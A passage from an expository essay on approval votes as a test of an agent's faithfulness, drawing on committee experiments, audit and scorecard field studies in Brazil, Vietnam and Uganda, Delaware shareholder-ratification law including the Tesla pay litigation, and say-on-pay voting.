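| 90% and 65% | 10% | 86% | 81% |
| 90% and 65% | 35% | 76% | 77% |
| 83% and 79% | 0 | 83% | 90% |
| 83% and 79% | 10% | 80% | 89% |
| 83% and 79% | 35% | 71% | 86% |

The non-experts should defer to the expert when she knows much more than they do, unless corruption is quite likely. If she knows only slightly more, everyone should vote even if she is certainly honest. The non-experts also need to coordinate. In the first row, if one of them votes and the other abstains, the committee is right only 77.5 percent of the time, because the one who votes can either agree with the expert or force a tie.

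People tend to defer too much. In an earlier experiment without corruption, Morton and Tyran had found that less informed members abstained about half the time even when the committee would have done better if everyone had voted. The possibility of corruption made non-experts significantly less likely to abstain. This increase in voting improved the committees' decisions when corruption was unlikely, but when it was more likely, the extra votes did not make up for the damage done by corrupt experts.

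A chance that the expert is corrupt could help the committee by persuading the other members to vote. In the treatment where the expert is right 83 percent of the time, the committee is right about 84 percent of the time if she is certainly honest and each of the other two members abstains half the time. If a 10 percent chance of corruption persuaded both of them always to vote, the committee would be right 89 percent of the time. A group could try to get the same benefit without a corrupt expert by reminding members who have read the file that their own judgement is useful.

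### Open and secret deliberation

The agent may be a group, such as a board of directors or a bargaining team. Full access would then include its discussions. Fehrler and Hughes (2018), in *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, tested what happens when committee members care about seeming competent. Each member received private information, which was more accurate for some types of member than for others. The committee then discussed the question and voted. Outsiders could see only the decision in one version, the decision and each member's vote in another, and the decision, votes and discussion in a third.

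Transparency made committees worse at combining what their members knew, both in discussion and in voting, and error rates differed sharply between transparency and secrecy. This happened even though subjects under transparency revealed more than the theory predicted.

Fehrler and Janas (2021), in *Delegation to a Group*, compared two ways of using such experts. A principal, the person they worked for, could either consult each expert individually and then decide, or let the experts discuss the question in secret and decide by majority vote. Competent experts who paid for information always learned the right answer, while less competent ones who paid sometimes learned nothing. After the decision, the principal learned the right answer and could revise her opinion of the experts.

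An expert who has learned nothing can admit it to colleagues in secret, but admitting it to the principal would expose her as less competent, so she guesses. Suppose one of two advisers to the growers knows which buyer is better and the other has no idea. If the advisers confer in secret, the second defers to the first and they choose the better buyer. If both must advise the growers openly, the second guesses, and their advice conflicts half the time. If the growers toss a coin whenever the advice conflicts, they choose the better buyer 75 percent of the time.

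Secrecy gives an expert less reason to pay for information, because nobody can see her contribution. Suppose half of all advisers are competent, the rest learn the answer half the time when they pay, and the growers expect both of their advisers to pay. If a competent adviser gives her advice openly, paying raises the growers' estimate of the chance that she is competent by 29 percentage points on average. If the growers see only the pair's joint decision, paying raises that estimate by only 6 points, since her colleague will probably find the answer anyway.

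In the laboratory, uninformed experts were more honest with each other than with the principal. Experts who decided as a group acquired less information in the treatment where it was most expensive, but the difference was much smaller than predicted. Delegating to the group led to more correct decisions in all three main treatments, which differed in the price of information.

More than 60 percent of principals in each treatment still chose to consult the experts individually, despite the worse results. To test whether principals simply liked being in charge, Fehrler and Janas added a treatment in which the group only gave advice and the principal always made the final decision. Fewer principals then chose individual consultation, but a majority still did. Some explained in a questionnaire that they were curious about what each expert would say. Growers may therefore insist on reading their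 bargaining team's internal messages even if doing so gets them worse contracts.

Like the expert in Prat's model, these experts only wanted to look competent and gained nothing from a wrong decision, so the results don't justify closed discussions for a team that might be taking bribes.

### Stakes, long records and factions

Experimenters can measure false approval and false rejection only because they have defined what a good agent is. The allocator who pays more is better, and which option is right for the committee doesn't depend on what its members think. These experiments therefore fit the evidential reading of the approval test. We can't use them to determine whether a negotiator should have prioritized a steady income over a high one, because that depends on what the growers' interests are.

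Error rates in laboratory experiments also depend on how hard the experimenter made the task. If allocators differ only slightly and luck varies a lot, even a perfect judge will often be wrong. Members of a real group may therefore make mistakes more or less often than experimental subjects did, though there is good reason to expect mistakes in the same direction.

These games involve small sums. Growers whose livelihoods depend on the contract may study the record more carefully, but they also have stronger reasons to blame someone for a bad year. In the allocator game, people still made errors when they were told and paid to weigh every round equally, so larger stakes alone may not eliminate such errors.

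A real record is also much harder to judge than a series of payments, because the allocator could not withhold documents or explain away a bad round. An experiment that gave subjects four hundred pages, some of them written to mislead, would be closer to the growers' problem, though it would take far longer to run.

Factions are perhaps the hardest feature of a real group to reproduce in the laboratory. Morton and Tyran's corrupt expert acted alone, and the members of a laboratory committee have no history together. Growers may have been neighbours for thirty years. Some will vote with a cousin whatever the file contains, and others will be influenced by who supported them in the last dispute.

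## Field experiments on disclosing politicians' conduct

Field experiments on disclosure study voters in real towns, who have a shared history and much at stake, unlike laboratory groups. Researchers randomly choose which voters learn how their representative has behaved. If the informed voters then vote differently from the others by more than chance would explain, the information caused the difference.

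These experiments only partly resemble the approval test. Voters received only a summary of the representative's conduct, and they chose between candidates instead of voting on whether one of them had been faithful. Comparing informed with uninformed voters helps with the second difference, since both groups have the same candidates to choose from. But the comparison measures how much a summary changes votes, and a large change could be for the worse.

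### Brazil's audit lottery

In 2003 Brazil's federal government began to pick municipalities by public lottery and audit how they had spent federal money. Ferraz and Finan, in *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), used the lottery to study the municipal elections of October 2004.

Ten to fifteen auditors spent about ten days in each municipality, checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints from residents. The government posted a summary of each report online and gave it to the media. Ferraz and Finan counted the violations that involved rigged procurement, diverted funds or inflated invoices. In one municipality, a road that should have cost about 1 million reais cost 5 million, and the contractor gave the mayor's family an apartment.

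Ferraz and Finan studied 373 mayors who could run for re-election. Voters could learn the audit findings on 205 of them before the election, while the other 168 were audited afterwards. Because both groups were eventually audited, Ferraz and Finan could compare mayors whose findings were available to voters before the election with equally corrupt mayors whose findings were not.

On average, an audit before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 3.6 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, runs from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 7. An average this close to zero might mean that voters ignored the audits, or that good reports helped some mayors about as much as bad reports hurt others.

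The re-election rates suggest that voters responded to the findings. When voters did not have them, about 40 percent of mayors won another term however corrupt they were, so re-election was almost no evidence of honesty. Among mayors whose findings were disclosed before the vote, about 53 percent of those with no violations won, against about 20 percent of those with three, a ratio of about 2.6. At those rates, if half of a group of mayors were clean and half had three violations, learning that one of them had won would raise the chance that he was clean from 50 to about 73 percent. The rates come from only about 40 mayors at each level of corruption, so the true ratio could be quite different.

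In Ferraz and Finan's preferred estimate, each additional violation in a report published before the election lowered a mayor's chance of re-election by 7 percentage points. The confidence interval runs from a loss of 15 points to a gain of 1. This estimate leaves out eleven municipalities with more than five violations, which Ferraz and Finan treat as outliers. With them included, the estimated loss falls to 3.8 points, and zero is well inside the interval. Treating so few cases as outliers is reasonable, but the result depends on that choice.

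The audits affected mayors' chances of re-election much more where a local AM radio station could broadcast the findings. The table gives the change in percentage points implied by the estimates that exclude the eleven outliers.

| Violations reported | All municipalities | No local station | One local station |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +7 | −3 | +24 |
| One | 0 | −5 | +6 |
| Two | −7 | −7 | −11 |
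| Three | −14 | −9 | −29 |

With the outliers included, the contrast is smaller. In places with one station, a clean mayor gained 17 points and a mayor with three violations lost 16. Nobody assigned radio stations at random, so places with them may differ in other ways. But the pattern held when Ferraz and Finan allowed the effect of an audit to vary with income, literacy, inequality and several other local characteristics. Newspapers and television made no detectable difference, which is plausible because few people in small municipalities read newspapers, and television carried little local news.

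Ferraz and Finan attribute the results to what voters already believed. Voters seem to have assumed that their mayor had committed about one violation, the median number, so a mayor with none was better than they expected and a mayor with three was worse.

This explanation poses a problem for the approval test. Suppose one group of growers expects any negotiator to pocket about $1,000 a season, and another expects complete honesty. If both read that their negotiator took $1,000, the first group may keep her and the second may dismiss her. The first group's approval would show only that she was no worse than they expected. Asking growers to write down a standard before they read the file would make the vote easier to interpret.

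Ferraz and Finan found no sign that mayors facing an election bribed the auditors, though these mayors had more to gain from doing so than mayors whose election was over. Auditors reported similar numbers of violations before and after the election, and they were no more lenient toward mayors from the president's or a governor's party. The auditors were well-paid federal employees whom the mayors had not chosen. Growers lack this protection if the negotiator compiles her own file.

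### Six trials of private messages

Journals are more likely to publish an experiment in which information changes votes than one in which it doesn't. To avoid this bias, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues planned seven coordinated trials in six countries, fixed their methods before seeing any data and committed to publishing whatever they found (*Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, 2019). The teams completed six trials, two in Uganda and one each in Benin, Brazil, Burkina Faso and Mexico. The seventh, on Indian politicians' criminal records, never took place.

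Within two months of an election, each team gave randomly chosen voters factual, nonpartisan information about an incumbent or the incumbent's party. The teams delivered it privately, by flyer, text message or video, and included a comparison with other politicians. Voters in Benin learned how active their representative was in the National Assembly, and voters in Burkina Faso learned about public services. Voters in Brazil, Mexico and one Ugandan trial learned about irregularities in local spending. Voters in the other Ugandan trial learned about candidates' policies and experience.

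Most of the teams first asked voters what they believed, so that good news would not cancel out bad news in the average. If a voter in Benin thought her representative took part a little more than other deputies, learning that he took part much less was bad news for her. The researchers expected good news to raise support for the incumbent and bad news to reduce it.

Neither good nor bad news about incumbents had a detectable effect on support for them. Among 24,007 voters, good news changed the share supporting the incumbent by 0.6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2.0 to 3.2. Bad news changed it by 0.4 points, with an interval from −2.8 to 3.5. The information did not detectably change turnout either.

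This null result is hard to attribute to flaws in the study. The researchers reran the analysis in 18,886 ways, covering the defensible choices they could have made. For good news and bad news alike, the effect on votes was significant in fewer than 1 percent of these analyses. The average effect of good news would have been significant only if the missing Indian trial had found an effect of at least 17 points. Votes were self-reported, but people saying what they think the researchers want to hear would tend to create a false effect of good news.

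The messages gave voters new information. Across the trials, the correlation between what voters believed about a politician's performance and the facts was only 0.05. But on average, the information did not change their view of the politician's honesty or effort, whether or not they found its source credible. How well voters understood the messages varied a lot between trials, and in some the teams struggled to get the information across at all. Dunning and colleagues conclude that the usual kind of campaign does not lead voters to revise their beliefs.

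Some variations had more effect. When three teams also gave voters the information in public, good news had a large effect, though most of it came from one trial, and bad news still had none. In Benin, messages worked better when the team explained why a representative's work in the assembly mattered, or when it reached several villages together. In one Ugandan trial, messages about district councillors had an effect but messages about district chairpersons did not, perhaps because voters already had firmer opinions of the more prominent office.

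The Mexican team examined official precinct-level results as well as its survey. It considered the official results more reliable because the survey's method for keeping answers secret had confused many voters. In the official results, performance information raised the incumbent's vote share, but by less where it revealed more malfeasance. Ferraz and Finan's explanation would fit here too if Mexican voters had expected worse than the information revealed.

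### Scorecards in Vietnam and Uganda

The Brazilian audits covered money that mayors had already spent. In *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine*, Malesky, Schuler and Tran (2012) studied disclosure in Vietnam's National Assembly, where politicians knew about it while they could still change their conduct. Vietnam is a single-party state.

In public, delegates there comment on draft laws, which rarely embarrasses anyone, and question ministers, which can be embarrassing. The questioning takes place over two days near the end of each month-long session. The assembly already published transcripts of everything delegates asked, but the files were hard to find and each ran to two hundred pages or more. The researchers and several assistants took over a month to count what each delegate had said.

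The researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, which created a page for each of 144 delegates chosen at random from 462. Before the mid-2010 session, each of these delegates received a hand-delivered letter saying that a large audience was following the page and that the newspaper would post all the delegate's speeches and questions there every day. The page also had a scorecard that counted the delegate's speeches, questions, criticisms of government policy and questions about local interests, and compared these counts with other delegates' totals.

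The pages had no average effect on questioning. Compared with the previous session, delegates with a page asked 0.02 more questions than the others, with a confidence interval from −0.27 to 0.30. The share of their questions that were critical rose by 0.9 percentage points, with an interval from −2.6 to 4.5.

Where more constituents were online, however, delegates with a page asked fewer questions, and a smaller share of them were critical. For each additional internet subscription per 100 residents of the province, they asked 0.18 fewer questions (interval 0.13 to 0.23), and the critical share fell by 1.9 points (interval 1.2 to 2.5). In Hanoi and Ho Chi Minh City, with about eight subscriptions per 100 residents, this amounts to one fewer question and a 12-point drop in the critical share. The same delegates spoke more often on draft laws as internet use rose, so they seem to have replaced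 risky work with safe work that also counted on the scorecard.

Malesky and colleagues argue that delegates were worried about the party's leaders rather than the voters. The leaders tolerate some criticism in the assembly because they learn from it about discontent in the provinces, but they don't want the public to watch it. Delegates who expect an audience therefore conform, as the expert does in Prat's model. At the next election, in 2011, delegates with a page were 10 percent less likely to win another term, mainly because the leadership did not renominate them or placed them in harder districts. The researchers found no evidence that voters had responded to the pages.

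This part of the evidence is weaker than the randomised comparison. The experiment randomised which delegates got a page, but not which provinces had internet access. The average province had between one and two subscriptions per 100 residents, so the large effects come from a few unusual places. These effects are also less than half as large when the comparison is with a delegate's average over five earlier sessions instead of the last one. Anderson disputes the paper's conclusion in *Sunshine works*, a comment published by the World Bank. A cautious reading is that the scorecards did not improve delegates' work on average and may have silenced some of those the public could most easily watch.

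Scorecards worked better in some parts of Uganda. In *Information Dissemination, Competitive Pressure, and Politician Performance between Elections* (2018), Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch report that circulating scorecards on district councillors improved the councillors' performance, but only where their seats were competitive. In an earlier pilot, described by Malesky and colleagues, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein scored members of Uganda's parliament and found that those with scorecards were 50 percent more likely to take part in later sessions.

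### Why the results differ

The Brazilian audits and the private messages conflict less than they appear to, because the audit study measured who won and the message trials measured individual votes. A summary of a politician's conduct can change the result of a close election by changing only a few votes. Among mayors who ran again, each further violation reduced the margin of victory by 3.4 points, which is equivalent to 1.7 of every 100 voters switching from the mayor to his closest rival. The pooled trials would probably have missed a change that small, since they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a change in about five of every 100 votes.

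But the researchers also found that the private messages did not change voters' opinions of the politicians, so the way the information reached voters probably mattered as well. In Brazil, local radio hosts discussed the audits and rival candidates campaigned on them. One challenger showed the report on a large screen in the town center, and the mayor lost by 200 votes. Voters there could hear the same finding several times from people who explained why it mattered, while voters in the private trials received a flyer, a text message or a video. Surprise alone cannot explain the difference, because the private messages also contained much that voters did not know.

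Public news also helps voters act together. Suppose five of the nine growers want to replace the negotiator and four want to keep her. If the five split three to two between rival candidates, she keeps the job with four votes. Growers who know that everyone has heard the same bad report can more easily agree on one rival. This matters in most Brazilian municipalities, where the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. It matters less in the approval test, because the five can all vote no without agreeing on a successor.

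The importance of a credible alternative depends on whether one looks at votes or at conduct. Dunning and colleagues found no sign that information moved more votes where elections were closer, but in Uganda only councillors in competitive seats improved. Both findings can be true, because a councillor in a close race has reason to work harder if a few votes might lose him his seat, even if the scorecard changes hardly any. In Vietnam, there were fewer than two candidates per seat on average, and the party controlled who could stand. Growers would be in a similar position if the buyer could veto their choice of negotiator. Opening the negotiator's file to them might mainly make her more careful not to offend the buyer.

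How much warning the agent has also affects what disclosure achieves. A Brazilian mayor could not know whether the lottery would pick his municipality, and the audit covered earlier spending, so voters saw conduct that he had not arranged for them. In Vietnam and Uganda, disclosure came while politicians could still respond. It improved the work of some Ugandan councillors and may have moved Vietnamese delegates towards safer subjects. Growers could try to get some of both effects by telling the negotiator at the start that they will vote, then choosing by lot, after the season, which of her sales to examine most closely. An outside auditor might also help. Ferraz and Finan cite an experiment by Benjamin Olken in 608 Indonesian villages, where central audits reduced corruption in building projects more than efforts to get villagers to monitor the projects.

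## Shareholder and token-holder votes on managers' conduct

Judges in company cases regularly rule on whether voters knew enough for their verdict to count, which nobody had to do in the field experiments. When shareholders approve a deal and some of them later sue the directors over it, a court must decide whether the approval settles the matter. To do so, it has to define what makes a vote informed and free, and whose votes count. Many of the leading rulings come from Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies.

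### Approval without knowledge

Courts start from agency law, which covers anyone who acts on another person's behalf. If an agent does something without authority, the principal can ratify the act, which then binds her as if she had authorised it beforehand. Under section 4.06 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, ratification does not bind a principal who did not know the material facts when she gave it. The Ninth Circuit's *4.7 Ratification*, a model instruction for federal juries, similarly requires a conscious decision to approve, made with "full and complete knowledge of all relevant events".

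A related rule applies when an agent wants her principal to consent to disloyalty, such as buying from herself. Under Section 8.06 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), the consent is valid only if she acts in good faith, deals fairly and discloses every material fact that she knows or should know would affect the principal's judgement. The principal must also consent to a specific act, or to a type of act that the principal could expect. For example, growers who tell their negotiator to do whatever she thinks best have not agreed to let her sell the harvest to her own company.

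The legal scholar DeMott, in *Ratification*, gives an example of how careful courts can be about finding that a client approved a lawyer's unauthorized act. A lawyer settled his injured client's claim for $25,000 without permission, cashed the cheque and disappeared. The client recovered the same sum from a fund that compensates victims of dishonest lawyers. The insurer then argued that by taking this money he had ratified the settlement. The court would not conclude this without further investigation, because nothing the client had signed said that accepting the payment would approve what his lawyer had done.

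DeMott also points out that a principal may ratify a deal only because refusing would leave her worse off, as it would growers with ripe fruit and no other buyer. Many countries therefore limit by law how far ratifying a deal also releases the agent who made it.

These rules suit a single principal, who either knows a fact or does not. A company may have a million shareholders, most of whom will never open the documents it sends them. Company law therefore bases its test of a fully informed vote on what the company disclosed, so a vote can pass even if hardly any of the voters read the documents.

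### What makes a vote count in Delaware

The leading case is the Delaware Supreme Court's *Corwin v. KKR Financial Holdings LLC* (2015). The investment firm KKR had taken over KKR Financial Holdings, which mainly financed KKR's deals. KKR paid in its own shares, worth 35 percent more than the company's market price. Some of KKR Financial's shareholders sued for damages, arguing that KKR already controlled the company because a KKR affiliate ran it day to day and it would have had to pay a fee to end that arrangement. The court disagreed because KKR owned less than 1 percent of the shares, could not appoint directors and had no veto over the board.

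No controlling shareholder was on the other side of the merger, so the vote decided the case. The court held that if a fully informed, uncoerced majority of the disinterested shareholders approves such a merger, judges should apply the business judgment rule, under which they accept the decision without asking whether it was a good one.

A vote is fully informed if the company disclosed everything material. Courts usually count a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Delaware Supreme Court stressed troubling facts about the directors' behaviour, and leaving out one can deprive the vote of its effect. In this case, the company had disclosed the board's interests, KKR's interests and how the two sides had negotiated.

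A vote is coerced if something other than the merits of the deal pushes shareholders to approve it. *In re Saba Software* (2017), a later Delaware case, shows how this can happen without threats. Saba had failed to correct its accounts, and regulators had cancelled the registration of its shares, so shareholders could hardly sell them. The board then asked shareholders to choose between selling the whole company at a low price and keeping those shares. The court held that shareholders could plausibly claim coercion, since the board's failures had left them with no decent alternative.

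Counting only disinterested votes, which excludes anyone who stands to gain privately, can reverse a result. Suppose the buyer's friends hold 30 percent of the shares and all vote for a deal. Holders of another 25 percent also vote for it, and holders of the remaining 45 percent vote against. The deal has 55 percent support overall, but only 36 percent of the disinterested votes.

A vote that meets all three conditions usually ends a lawsuit for damages before shareholders can question witnesses or demand the directors' emails. It does not stop them from asking a court to block a deal before it closes. Shareholders who claim that the company concealed something must identify it before they can see most of the files that might reveal it. Delaware law lets them inspect some company records before they sue, but this helps only if someone wrote the concealed fact down.

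The Delaware Supreme Court gave two main reasons for trusting such votes. Shareholders can protect themselves by voting no, and they have money at stake, whereas judges are poorly placed to evaluate business decisions. These are good reasons to let shareholders have the last word, but weaker reasons to think that the directors were loyal. A shareholder offered $135 for a share that trades at $100 will probably vote yes because she prefers the deal to no deal, even if a loyal board could have got $150.

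### Why a majority cannot excuse waste

Even an informed majority of shareholders cannot excuse waste, which is an exchange so one-sided that nobody of ordinary, sound business judgement would call it fair. In *Michelson v. Duncan* (1979), the Delaware Supreme Court held that only a unanimous vote can excuse it. The main reason is that the company's money belongs to all the shareholders. If five of nine growers vote to give their negotiator $9,000 from the common fund in return for nothing, each of the nine loses $1,000. The five are free to give away their own $5,000, but their vote doesn't entitle them to give away the $4,000 that belongs to the four who voted no.

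Some judges have doubted that the exception is needed. In *Harbor Finance Partners v. Huizenga* (1999), Vice Chancellor Leo Strine asked how a court could find that no reasonable person would approve an exchange when a majority of informed, disinterested shareholders had just approved it. But that majority might have voted out of loyalty to a founder or without reading the papers. The exception gives dissenters some protection in such cases, though they can seldom prove that the company got nothing of value in return.

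### Tesla's 2018 award to Elon Musk

In January 2018, the board of the carmaker Tesla approved the largest pay award in the history of public companies for its chief executive, Elon Musk. Each of the award's twelve parts gave him options to buy 1 percent of Tesla's shares once the company reached one target for its market value and one for its operations. If Tesla met every target, the options could be worth up to $55.8 billion, but if it met none, he would get nothing. Shareholders approved the award in March with about 73 percent of the votes that Musk and his brother did not control.

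Richard Tornetta, a shareholder, sued that June. In *Tornetta v. Musk* (2024), Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick of the Delaware Court of Chancery ruled that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty, and she cancelled the award. Musk owned only 21.9 percent of Tesla, but McCormick found that he had controlled this transaction. According to Morris James' *Chancery Invalidates Elon Musk's $55.8 Billion Pay Package*, she based this finding on his stake, his standing as a "superstar CEO", his close ties with the directors who were supposed to bargain with him, and his dominance of the process. Musk testified that he had in effect negotiated against himself.

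When a controller is on both sides of a deal, Delaware judges apply their strictest test, entire fairness. The defendants must prove that the process and the price were fair. An informed vote by the other shareholders would have shifted this burden to Tornetta. But in its proxy statement (the document a company sends shareholders before a vote), Tesla had described key directors as independent, although several had close ties to Musk. According to the law firm Dechert, the statement also misdescribed or left out material facts about how the two sides had negotiated. The burden therefore stayed with the defendants, who could not meet it.

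Shareholders in 2018 could read exactly what Musk would receive and when, but they didn't have an accurate account of how the directors had agreed to it, which is the information an approval test most needs. Producing that account took a long lawsuit, in which Tornetta's lawyers obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of documents and questioned seventeen witnesses before a trial with 1,704 exhibits. If the 2018 vote had ended the case at the start, people outside Tesla might never have learned that the vote was uninformed.

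### A second vote, with the ruling attached

Tesla's board responded by putting the same award to a second shareholder vote in June 2024. This time shareholders had a far better account of the directors' conduct, because Tesla enclosed the court's 200-page opinion with the proxy statement. According to Stites & Harbison's *Second Time's No Charm*, disinterested shareholders cast 72 percent of their votes in favour.

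This was almost exactly the same result as in 2018, but the opinion may still have influenced shareholders. Tesla had since met all the targets, the highest of which was a market value of $650 billion, and shareholders had grown much richer. Some may therefore have thought better of the award, offsetting others who thought worse of the board. Many of the shareholders were also different people six years later.

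The vote also did not clearly show whether shareholders thought the directors had been faithful in 2018, because they voted on the award and were not asked that question. A shareholder could agree with all of McCormick's opinion and still vote for the award because she wanted Musk to stay. He had said in January 2024 that he would prefer to develop artificial intelligence outside Tesla unless he had about a quarter of the votes. Tesla also warned that replacing the cancelled award with a new one might lead to an accounting charge of more than $25 billion. Tornetta argued that the vote was coerced, but McCormick did not need to decide whether it was.

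The directors asked McCormick to change her ruling in light of the vote. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Opinion Awarding Attorney's Fees and Denying Motion to Revise the Post-Trial Opinion* (2024), she refused, on four grounds:

- A party that loses a trial cannot reopen it with evidence that it created afterwards.
- Ratification is a defence, which defendants must raise in time. These defendants raised it six years after Tornetta sued and five months after they lost.
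- In a deal with a controlling shareholder, a vote alone can do no more than shift the burden of proof.
- Tesla had misled shareholders about what their vote would do.

McCormick considered each ground sufficient. The rules on evidence and timing don't concern how well shareholders understood the award, but a group that uses the approval test needs similar rules. Suppose an unfaithful negotiator has a 27 percent chance of passing any one vote, as in the earlier example of nine independent growers. If the negotiator can call a new vote after every loss, and the growers' impressions are fresh each time, the chance of passing at least once is 61 percent after three votes and 79 percent after five. McCormick worried that directors would have little reason to behave if they could undo any judgment against them with a shareholder vote.

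The defendants replied that a late vote is better because shareholders have "complete hindsight". But the directors' duty in 2018 was to bargain for the company using what they knew then. Hindsight helps people decide whether the award turned out well, but Tesla's later success is little evidence of whether the directors met that duty. DeMott sees a similar problem in ordinary ratification. A principal who can watch the market before deciding whether to ratify has something like a free option, and her decision reflects price movements as much as the agent's conduct.

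The ground about control depends on the difference between what a vote can do in law and what shareholders want. McCormick cites an earlier chancellor, William Allen, who listed four possible effects of an informed vote: it could be a complete defence, make the court's test easier to pass, shift the burden of proof, or do nothing. In Delaware, a vote has less effect when the conflict of interest is more serious. A controlling shareholder could get the lenient test only by agreeing, before bargaining over terms began, that the deal would need approval from both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. If he could agree to this later, he could trade it for better terms. Tesla had a committee in 2024, by then down to one director, but the bargaining had taken place in 2017 and early 2018.

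More fundamentally, the defendants argued that shareholders are the principals and directors their agents, so shareholders may approve whatever they like. McCormick answered that Delaware law applies agency rules to companies only by analogy, and treats directors more like trustees. A principal can give her agent orders, but shareholders generally cannot tell directors how to run the company. They depend on the directors' loyalty, and a majority's approval does not remove the protection that loyalty gives the other shareholders.

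The disclosure ground is the most surprising, because Tesla had told shareholders a great deal about the directors' conduct. The problem was its description of what the vote could do. Tesla had said that a yes vote could "extinguish" claims for breach of duty and cure the wrongs the court had found. McCormick held that no such vote could do this after a trial. Tesla had also warned that a court might find the ratification defective, but she considered the warning too vague to correct the misleading statements.

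Tesla could have told shareholders that no Delaware court had ever reversed a trial verdict because of a shareholder vote, even though nobody could be sure what this vote would do until the judge ruled. It is sensible to require that voters be told what their vote will do. Growers who believe that a yes will irrevocably release the negotiator's fee may study the file more carefully than growers who think they are only sending a message, and may also vote differently.

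### What the Delaware Supreme Court left open

On 19 December 2025, the Delaware Supreme Court restored Musk's award without deciding what effect the second vote had. O'Connell's *Current Month (December 2025)* (2025) quotes the justices as having "varying views" on whether the defendants had done wrong. They agreed only that cancelling the award was an improper remedy. Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Restores Musk's Tesla Compensation* explains that a court can properly cancel a deal only if it can put everyone back where they were before it. Musk had already met the targets, so cancellation left him unpaid for six years of work.

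The justices mentioned in a footnote that they could have reached the same result in other ways, including by holding that the 2024 vote had ratified the award, according to Mondaq's *Delaware Corporate Law at an Inflection Point*. They did not do so, and Wilson Sonsini's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Rescission of Elon Musk's Pay Package* confirms that the effect of the vote remains undecided. The court therefore neither approved nor rejected McCormick's four grounds. Tornetta received $1 in damages, and his lawyers' fee fell from $345 million to about $54.5 million.

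By then Tesla had moved its legal home to Texas. In November 2025 its shareholders approved a new award for Musk worth up to $1 trillion, on the condition that he could not collect twice if the 2018 award was reinstated. Reuters reported that Texas law allowed him to vote his own stake of about 15 percent this time, so the published result included the votes of the shareholder with the most to gain.

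### Delaware's new rules

In March 2025, while the Tesla appeal was pending, Delaware's legislature amended section 144 of the state's company law, which deals with conflicts of interest. The change made it easier for directors and controlling shareholders to protect their deals from legal challenge. The table compares the main effects of an informed, uncoerced vote by disinterested shareholders.

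| Kind of deal | Effect of the vote before 2025 | Effect of the vote now |
|---|---|---|
| Merger with a buyer who does not control the company | Courts defer, except over waste | The same |
| Deal with a controlling shareholder, company stays public | Shifts the burden of proof | Protects the deal |
| Controlling shareholder buys out everyone else | Shifts the burden of proof | Protects the deal only if an independent committee also approves |

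The amendments also narrow the definition of a controlling shareholder. A shareholder with neither a majority of the votes nor the right to choose most of the board now counts as one only if he has at least a third of the votes and as much power over the company's management as a majority owner would have. Musk's 21.9 percent would not be enough, however dominant he was in practice. The amendments do not apply to lawsuits begun by 17 February 2025, so they did not affect Tornetta's case.

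In *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group* (2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the new law against shareholders' claim that it unconstitutionally limited the power of the Court of Chancery. Disclosure now matters more, because a vote that used to shift the burden of proof can now end the case, which gives a company more to gain by misleading its shareholders. The vote must still be informed, and on McCormick's findings the 2018 vote would still have failed that requirement.

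The legislature also allowed a committee of disinterested directors to approve most deals with a controlling shareholder without a shareholder vote. For these deals, a company can now seek approval from either the committee or the shareholders, whichever it expects to be friendlier.

### How often shareholders say no

Outside of lawsuits, most American public companies have had to hold an advisory shareholder vote on executive pay at least once every three years since 2011. The board may ignore the result. According to counts by the pay consultancy Semler Brossy, average support has been around 90 percent, and about 1 to 4 percent of the votes fail in a typical year. Because almost every plan passes, passing is weak evidence that a plan deserves approval. If 80 percent of plans deserve approval and 98 percent get it, a yes vote raises the chance that a plan deserves it to at most about 82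 percent.

The size of the majority is more informative than the result alone, and an advisory vote can discipline managers even when they win it. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS), the largest proxy adviser, examines how a board has responded if support for its pay plan drops below 70 percent. Directors who ignore such a result risk losing votes at their own re-election. *Say on Pay Votes and CEO Compensation* (2013), by Fabrizio Ferri and David Maber, found that British companies often responded to large protest votes by removing terms investors disliked, such as generous payments to dismissed executives.

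Much of the variation in support depends on what the advisers recommend. Their influence is hard to measure, since a bad pay plan would attract both a negative recommendation and negative votes. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at companies whose shareholder returns fell below the median for their industry. Companies just below this line were very similar to those just above it, but were more likely to get a negative recommendation. By comparing the two groups, Nadya Malenko and Yao Shen estimated in *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016) that a negative recommendation lowers support by about 25 percentage points.

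The raw gap has stayed large since then. In Semler Brossy's annual counts, support has usually been 20 to 35 points lower where ISS opposed the pay plan. Some of this gap reflects bad plans, so it is a less clean measure of the advisers' influence than the earlier estimate. A plan that would have had 90 percent support keeps a comfortable majority after losing 25 points. Shareholders approved Musk's award in 2018 and again in 2024, although both leading advisers opposed it each time.

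If a quarter of the votes follow one firm, those votes add little information beyond that firm's reading of the record. Following an adviser may still be better than voting without reading anything, depending on how good the adviser is. David Larcker, Allan McCall and Gaizka Ormazabal give some reason for doubt in *Outsourcing Shareholder Voting to Proxy Advisory Firms* (2015). They found that many companies changed their pay plans before the vote to fit the advisers' published policies, and that share prices tended to fall when companies made these changes. Directors who know how an adviser will judge them can design pay to satisfy the adviser, much as Prat's expert chooses whatever makes her look able.

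Glass Lewis, the second-largest adviser, has announced that from 2027 it will stop issuing one standard set of recommendations and will help clients apply their own policies. JPMorgan's asset managers stopped using outside advisers in 2026 and now rely partly on an AI system. Letting clients apply their own policies might make their votes more independent, unless they all choose similar ones from the same menu.

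### Votes without a stake

Companies count votes by share, so someone who owns a tenth of the company has a tenth of the votes. The Delaware Supreme Court trusts shareholders to vote for what makes the company more valuable because they have money at stake in proportion to their votes. But an investor can keep the votes while passing the financial stake to somebody else.

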